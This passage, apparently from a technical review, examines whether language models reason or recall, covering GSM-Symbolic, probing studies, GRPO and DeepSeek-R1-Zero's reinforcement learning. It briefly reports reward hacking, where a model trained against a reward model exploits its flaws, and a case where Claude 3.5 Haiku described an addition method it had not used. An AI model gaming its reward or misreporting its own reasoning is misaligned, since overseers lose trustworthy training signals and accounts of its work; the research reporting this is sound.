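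GPT-4 was also better at common tasks than at rare ones of the same difficulty. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence containing the words "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

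Pure recall doesn't explain these results, because GPT-4 can't have stored the unlikely messages it decoded correctly. More plausibly, it combined an unreliable decoding procedure with an estimate of what the text was likely to say. Suppose its reading of the letters favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of the ordinary sentence. If the model decoded the letters perfectly, how common each sentence is would make no difference.

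*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of these tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says the effect holds across a range of models and tasks. A model with a better procedure relies less on guessing, so the size of the effect in 2023 is a poor guide to later models.

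### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how well models answer familiar questions when the numbers change. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates, filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers, and gave the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test to 25 models.

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, and their scores varied from one version to another. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

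Statisticians would expect much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions independently, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument and tests whether each model's average drop could be due to chance. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

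The new questions also had larger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals from 100 to 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get the three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

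Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the models. If a question is hard for a model, the model will tend to miss many of its 50 variants, so the variants are not independent tests. To account for this, their statistical model gave each template its own level of difficulty. Eight language models showed a significant drop when considered individually, but only Phi-2 did after a correction for testing 20 models at once.

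Eight of the 20 models were base models, so these results are among the more useful on next-word training. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if changing the numbers had no effect. The p-values are uncorrected.

| Base model | Original questions | New numbers | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | −7.0 | 0.030 |
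| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | 20.9% | −3.1 | 0.321 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | +2.5 | 0.511 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 38.0% | 33.0% | −5.0 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.0% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.026 |
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.024 |

The rerun also casts doubt on two of the original figures. In Długosz and colleagues' comparison, the original scores fall 24 points for Gemma 7B and rise 14 for Llama 3 8B. Each model's score on the new questions is identical to that of its instruction-trained version, which looks like a copying error. Both models were among the four with significant changes in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

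Nineteen of the 20 models still did at least slightly worse with new numbers, so there may be a small real effect. But all the models took the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would look worse on the variants. Phi-2 is the clearest exception. Its drop disappeared when it wrote a Python function and the computer did the arithmetic, which Długosz and colleagues take as a sign that it struggles with larger numbers. But most of the drop remained after they adjusted for the size of the numbers, so stored answers to the original questions may explain part of it, especially as Phi-2 also did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

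### Details that don't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues' second test, GSM-NoOp, is harder to dismiss. They added a statement that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, like the baker's sales from the day before. Scores fell by up to 65%, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse. One would expect this from models that follow a surface cue such as "use every number in the question".

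But a reader may have good reason to use an extra number. People who set questions seldom mention that some of the fruit is unusually small unless they want the reader to leave it out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a repeat of the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of them base models. Because the original questions were never released, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than without the statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

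The result suggests that recent models can ignore a plainly irrelevant number, but the filter may have made the test too easy. It removed a statement about what an item had cost the month before, which a careful pupil would ignore. A language model checking for ambiguity may also flag the same statements that mislead language models. A second auditing model would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops on those questions were still too small to distinguish from chance. Questions that people had checked for ambiguity would make a better test.

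### Reading the steps inside a model

Tests of this kind compare only questions and answers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch so that they could control everything the models had seen and examine how the models worked. The models used the GPT-2 design with a newer way of encoding each token's position. They learned by predicting the next token in text that consisted entirely of computer-generated word problems with worked solutions.

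Each problem states how several quantities depend on one another. The statements are in shuffled order, and some aren't needed. A simplified example is "Each dance studio has 17 daypacks. Each film studio has 13 backpacks. Central High has as many film studios as these two numbers together." To keep the arithmetic easy, all calculations use remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. The difficulty is deciding which quantities to calculate and in what order.

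The researchers made sure that no test problem shared a solution template with a training problem, even ignoring names and numbers. Problems with 15 operations had at least 7 billion possible templates, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same difficulty as its training data. It also handled problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

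Ye and colleagues then used probing, training a simple classifier to predict something about the problem from the model's internal activity. They found that the model had computed which quantities it would need before it wrote the first step. Consistent with this, its solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation. They could also predict some of its mistakes from its internal activity before it began to write. A fixed rule like "multiply the first two numbers" could not produce these results, because the order of the sentences was random.

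This is strong evidence that next-word prediction can teach a model a general procedure. But the model had trained only on this type of problem, so the result shows what a model can learn from a very large number of worked examples of the test task, not what it learns from ordinary web pages. The researchers warn against applying their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached some multi-step answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas internally and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step helped cause the answer. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that operated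 alongside the two-step route.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the model computed the approximate sum and another computed the last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. This works for many pairs of numbers, so it counts as a general procedure, although it isn't the one that schools teach. When the model was asked how it had found the sum, its answer described the usual method of carrying the 1, which it hadn't used. The model had also been trained further after next-word training. Anthropic's method gave useful insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried.

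### Too many combinations to store

A counting argument can rule out recall without access to the training data. Yu, Kaur and colleagues used it in 2023 for Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must write a short text that is on a given topic and shows several skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular kind of logical inference. Each prompt combines k skills chosen at random from a list of N, so there are C(N, k) possible combinations.

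| Skills combined (k) | From a list of 100 | From a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166 million |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 41 billion |
| 5 | 75 million | 8.3 trillion |

Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would make 150 billion passages of 100 tokens each. With 1,000 skills, there are 55 times as many combinations of five skills as there are passages. With 100 skills, there are far fewer combinations than passages, so the argument also depends on how rare the skills are. If each skill appears in one passage in 100, independently of the others, all five appear together in one passage in 10 billion, or about 15 in the whole collection. If only one passage in 1,000 is on the required topic, the collection probably contains no passage on that topic with all five skills.

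Real skills are not independent. A writer who uses irony, for example, probably also uses metaphor more often than average. A long passage can also show more than five skills. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that combining a few more skills makes up for these errors. Yu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills and took this as a sign that it could combine skills in ways it had not seen.

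The argument rules out copying whole answers, but a model could still rely on surface cues for each skill. For example, it might use a stock phrase about life being a journey as its metaphor and still satisfy the grader. The argument also applies only to random combinations of skills. Exam questions tend to combine skills in the same few ways every year, and training text may cover those combinations well.

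### Which mixture fits the evidence

Recall probably accounts for most correct answers to purely factual questions, but it accounts for much less of the success on school arithmetic. The Gemma 2 9B base model scored 69% on the original GSM8K questions and 61% when the numbers in them were changed. Even if the whole drop occurred because memorized answers no longer worked, recall would account for only about a ninth of the model's original score. For Phi-2, it could account for up to a third.

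Procedures that models learned from many similar examples best explain the rest. They are narrower and less reliable than the word "reasoning" suggests. They work better for common tasks and common answers, and learning one kind of calculation seems to help little with another. The share due to surface cues is the hardest to estimate, because a model relying on a cue can still answer correctly when the numbers change, just as one using a real procedure can. Cues probably contributed to the 2024 failures on questions with irrelevant details, but some of those failures came from reasonable readings of a badly written question.

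Next-word training can produce procedures that solve new questions, but the evidence suggests that it produces many separate procedures for familiar kinds of problem rather than one ability that works on any problem. A high exam score may not show which of these a model has, because an exam can cover many familiar kinds of problem. The evidence on base models comes mostly from small models and school mathematics. The leading models tested in 2026 handle changed questions much better, but training after the next-word stage may account for much of the improvement.

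## How reinforcement learning on test-like problems works

After next-word training, developers of recent products use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

### Two kinds of training signal

Suppose a training document contains the problem about the baker who fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, followed by the solution "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18". In next-word training, every token of the solution is a target, the "and" after the comma as much as the "48". For each prediction, the model receives the document's text up to that point, even if it would have written something else.

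In RLVR, the model receives only the question. It writes a whole solution, building on its own earlier tokens, mistakes included. The checker has the answer, 18, but no worked solution. It gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is 18 and 0 otherwise, whatever the steps. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) write as

J(θ) = E[r(o, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, o is an attempt, a is the reference answer and r is the reward. E is the average over the training questions and the attempts the model might write.

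A solution of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 targets in next-word training but only one number in RLVR. However, RLVR needs no worked solutions, and it can reward a method that appears nowhere in the training text. Because the model learns only from its own attempts in RLVR, it learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves. A model trained to reproduce worked solutions can learn methods it would never have found on its own. This can happen in next-word training and in supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which often comes before RLVR.

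### Checks and preferences

RLVR and RLHF can use the same algorithm but differ in where the reward comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLVR as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. RLVR uses a fixed rule to assign the reward, while for RLHF developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

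The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its R1 model, as the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Rules scored answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems. A reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers scored the helpfulness of other answers. Another DeepSeek model had judged these pairs, so human judgment can enter RLHF quite indirectly. Guo and colleagues used no reward models for reasoning problems because a model trained against one for a long time tends to exploit its flaws, which is a form of reward hacking. For the same reason, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage.

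A rule that checks only the final answer rewards a correct number even when it came from two mistakes that cancelled out. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it rewards a random guess a quarter of the time. It also can't score most proofs, so DeepSeek left them out.

### Practice problems and test questions

The table shows the reasoning problems that DeepSeek used, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of the paper, which includes the supplementary details.

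| Type | Number of problems | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exams and competitions | 26,000 | Compares the final number or formula with the answer |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Runs the program on hidden test cases |
| Bug fixes from public projects | 8,000 | Runs the project's tests |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the answer |
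| Logic problems and puzzles | 15,000 | Compares the option or number with the answer |

This is a strong form of test-task training, because the problems resemble those on popular benchmarks and the checker scores answers much as those benchmarks do.

Training on test-like problems is legitimate as long as the test questions themselves are excluded. DeepSeek took its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023, and removed any that shared 10 consecutive tokens with a test question or its solution. The same filter removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledged that paraphrases could get past the filter, and that benchmarks published before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

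Training on the test itself can happen by accident, as when copies of ZebraLogic puzzles got into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. A leak at this stage matters even if it includes no worked solutions, because the checker rewards attempts that match the correct answer, and over many attempts the model can learn to give that answer.

### One step of GRPO

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that chooses what to do, here which token to write. One training step works as follows.

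1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 or 0.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. It changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

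Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the baker problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones add up to zero.

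Subtracting the mean reward for a question shows how an answer compares with the model's other answers to it. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer only slightly if the question is easy and most answers are correct, but strongly if the question is hard and correct answers are rare.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
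| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a wrong solution multiplies correctly and then subtracts incorrectly, the update makes both steps less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, but good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so over many groups they should become more likely overall. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a reward model scores each step.

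To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, GRPO limits how much each answer can contribute. It calculates ρ, the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated weights to its probability when the model wrote it. The answer then contributes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ within the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase its contribution further. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. Guo and colleagues found that low values discarded too much of the signal and high values could make training unstable.

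An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually needs a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward partway through an answer. This is difficult for long chains of thought, because the model being trained may later correct what it has written. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's mean reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit seems to be convenience.

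If all the answers in a group are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. The model therefore needs many sampled answers to learn from a very hard problem. With a success rate of 1%, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. It rises to 15% with groups of 16 and 47% with groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards groups that are all correct or all wrong. As a result, the model learns mostly from problems it solves some of the time.

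### The best outcome under a penalty

The full GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model at the start of reinforcement learning. This discourages changes that earn no reward, such as a decline in the quality of the writing. If the reference is the base model, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x, and π(y|x) is the trained model's probability. Ignoring GRPO's other details, the aim is to maximise

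Σ π(y|x) r(y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away.

The solution is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, we can divide the right-hand side by its sum over all answers, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*.

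Suppose the base model solves a problem 5% of the time and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e⁴, or about 54.6, and leaves the wrong answers as they are before rescaling. The success rate becomes

(0.05 × 54.6) / (0.05 × 54.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.74

A base rate of 1% would rise to about 36%, and one of 0.1% to about 5%. A rate of zero would stay at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The formula also preserves the proportions among correct answers, so if the base model used one valid method three times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio.

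Actual training only approximates this result. It takes a limited number of steps and estimates the value of each step from a few samples. Language models normally give every possible string some probability, so the practical obstacle is that correct answers can be too rare to ever be sampled. Developers also change the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both leave it out, the first to encourage the model to explore. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 for R1-Zero, the first model in its R1 project, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from the base during training.

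The formula also treats each problem separately, although the model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on the baker problem might teach a model to keep track of what remains, which could help it with the bus problem it had never solved. Once it solves that problem occasionally, it can learn from those successes too. Training on one problem can also make the model worse at another. The rule that zero stays at zero is therefore exact for a single problem at the optimum, but not for a model that practises on thousands. How often practice on one problem leads to success on another is part of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability.

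### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of RLVR in January 2025 with R1-Zero. The model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because worked solutions written by people might limit the methods the model would try. It used a short prompt template to tell the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. It gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the markers properly.

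At each training step, the program used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. The listed reasoning problems total only 88,000, so R1-Zero may not have practised on exactly those problems.

Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. During training, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the peer-reviewed paper. When it answered each problem repeatedly and only its most common answer counted, it solved 86.7%. The first preprint gave a single-attempt score of 71.0%, which some accounts repeat, including *Brief analysis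 of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

The starting score may understate what the base model could do, because it was measured using the prompt template without solved examples, and base models often need examples to pick up a format. Some of the early improvement could therefore have come from learning to present an answer properly. Learning the format is unlikely to explain most of the 62-point gain, especially since accuracy on the hardest group of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90% over training, while accuracy on the easier groups soon levelled off.

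Contamination is also possible, because the base model's training data ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME, although DeepSeek filtered the data for test questions. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad took place after that date, so R1-Zero could not have memorised its problems, though it had trained extensively on competition mathematics. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the olympiad, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base.

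R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, to thousands of tokens. Training did not reward length itself, so answers most likely grew because longer attempts were more often correct. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

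The longer answers contained more self-checking. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

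These counts show a change in style but don't measure how much the checking helped, since a model can write "let me verify" without finding any mistakes. R1-Zero also didn't have to learn self-checking from scratch. DeepSeek says the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It says this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

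The method also worked on models other than DeepSeek's. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a range of open base models and found large gains in accuracy and longer answers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning, a reward for keeping to one language, and the preference rewards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how well a model's answers please users, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. Mathematics scores changed much less. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. It scored 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad, lower than R1-Zero.

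### How much compute this stage takes

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that cost $202,000. The further stages of R1 brought the total to $294,000. These figures leave out the cost of the base model, which the reinforcement learning needed as its starting point.

By a rough estimate, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 4% as much computing time as pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming 6 operations per active parameter for each token. If each GPU ran at 350 trillion operations per second, that is about 2.6 million GPU-hours.

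Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, according to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Reinforcement learning therefore takes at least 8 operations per parameter for each token, because the model must generate the token and then train on it. A group of 16 answers with 10,000 tokens each would take nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations on DeepSeek's model and produce only 16 rewards. Generation is also slow because the model writes one token at a time.

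*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that a much larger share can be worthwhile. In experiments that split a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. This trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger, and developers may not choose the split that works best in experiments.

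Direct evidence from developers is patchier. *Thomson* (2026), a report on one family of models, calculates training compute for each stage by multiplying the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Each reinforcement learning stage used 32 extra Nvidia B200 processors just to run a language model that scored the answers. One reward was for how understandable the model's research reports were, which no simple rule could check.

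Two training runs with the same total compute can therefore use it very differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used for writing attempts, updating the weights and scoring answers. If the total is fixed, a larger model or a scorer that uses more compute means fewer attempts or fewer updates. None of these studies shows how much compute the leading companies use for reinforcement learning on their largest models.

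### Rewarding thought during pretraining

RLVR needs problems with known answers, which are much scarcer than ordinary text. Two methods from 2025 avoid this limit by treating the next token of a text as the answer. The model writes a chain of thought before predicting the token, and its reward depends on the prediction.

Dong and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). Many tokens are easy to predict without thinking, so they use a smaller model to find positions in a text where the next token is uncertain. At each of these positions, the model being trained writes eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model using these rewards.

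The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's chains of thought. On the hardest positions in new text, the RPT model reached 23.75% accuracy, while the original model got 20.43% when it predicted the token directly. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, where both models reasoned before answering, the RPT model scored 71.1% and the original 68.9%. They then gave both models the same RLVR, after which the RPT model scored 58.3% on a set of 200 problems and the original 52.7%. With so few problems, a score in this range has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance may account for part of the lead.

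The starting model could already reason at length, so this was not pretraining from scratch, despite the name. The training text was 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. The results don't show that RPT would teach a base model to reason from ordinary web pages.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, tested a related method on base models. RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, rewards a thought by how much it improves the prediction:

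r = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights gives the true token without a thought. Suppose p̄ is 0.2. A thought that raises the probability to 0.5 earns ln 2.5, or +0.92, and one that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69. Unlike RPT's reward, this one gives credit for a better prediction even if the true token is still not the model's first choice. On average, it equals how much the thought lowers the next-word loss. The model writes 16 thoughts for each chosen position, and the program subtracts their mean reward from each thought's reward, as in GRPO.

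The researchers first applied RLP to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% for a copy given ordinary next-word training on the same text. RLP needs much more computation per token, so they also compared the methods at equal compute on another collection of text. The RLP model averaged 43.4% after 170 million tokens, while the next-word model averaged 38.0% after 6 billion. RLP also beat the researchers' own version of RPT, by 42.9% to 35.7% at equal compute. Training on plain web pages produced gains, as did training on worked problems, so practice on the type of test is less likely to explain all of the improvement.

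A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model gained the most. Its average rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after RLP on 250 million tokens, and its MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 78.8%. The model had already trained on nearly 20 trillion tokens, and 250 million more could hardly have taught it that much about MMLU's 57 subjects, so much of the gain probably came from better use of what it already knew. Later training closed most of the gap. After the same fine-tuning and RLVR, the RLP version averaged 68.1% and the ordinary version 65.3%. For the small Qwen3 model, RLP's lead over extra next-word training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6.

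## Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The training may have taught the model mathematics it couldn't do before. Or it may have made the model do reliably what it had previously done only occasionally, in which case most of the ability came from next-word training. The model may also have memorized some of the answers and become better at recalling them.

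### Elicitation and acquisition

Elicitation means getting a model to use an existing ability more often, and acquisition means giving it a new one. One attempt per problem is a poor way to tell them apart, because a model that solves a problem one time in fifty will usually fail, just like a model that can't solve it at all. Researchers therefore compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k as large as 256 or 1,024. If the base model solves a problem in that many attempts, it probably had some ability to solve it before reinforcement learning. If only the trained model solves it, training may have added the ability.

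Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does far better. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better, because it eventually solves B, which the trained model never does.

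Training can cause such a loss without penalising a right answer to B. If the model solves B 2% of the time, most groups of eight attempts at B contain no right answer and so give no training signal, while the updates for A change weights that the model also uses for B. Training only approximates the optimum of the penalised objective, which would never lower the success rate on a training problem.

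The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, affects the conclusion. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the test would usually miss its ability. But given enough attempts, a program that typed random tokens would solve any problem. Pass@k at large k therefore measures how likely a model is to find an answer within a realistic number of attempts.

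### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many models and tests in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They mostly used models that other groups had already trained with RLVR, and compared each with the model it started from.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
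| Programming | An instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics comparisons start from true base models. The others start from models that already had some further training, because reinforcement learning tends to be unstable without it.

Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limited the sampler to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This cutoff removes rare continuations, so a model that has come to strongly favor one approach may never produce another.

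With one attempt per question, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two trained models known for their results on that test started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The curves for the programming and image tests were similar.

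The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models could not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

To see how the difference develops, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

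| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 kept rising quickly on the training problems but hardly moved on the test problems, while pass@256 fell on both. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had trained on the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. R1-Zero made only 1.6 passes through its much larger set. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems too many times.

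The base model also doesn't always score higher. The researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same model. On MATH500, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat it. The study is good evidence that these training runs added few newly solvable problems. The claim that reinforcement learning shrinks the set of solvable problems is less secure, because it depends on the test and the length of training.

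A loss of variety explains part of the narrowing. Trained models spread their probability over fewer continuations, so their repeated attempts resemble one another. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

### Whether the solutions were already there

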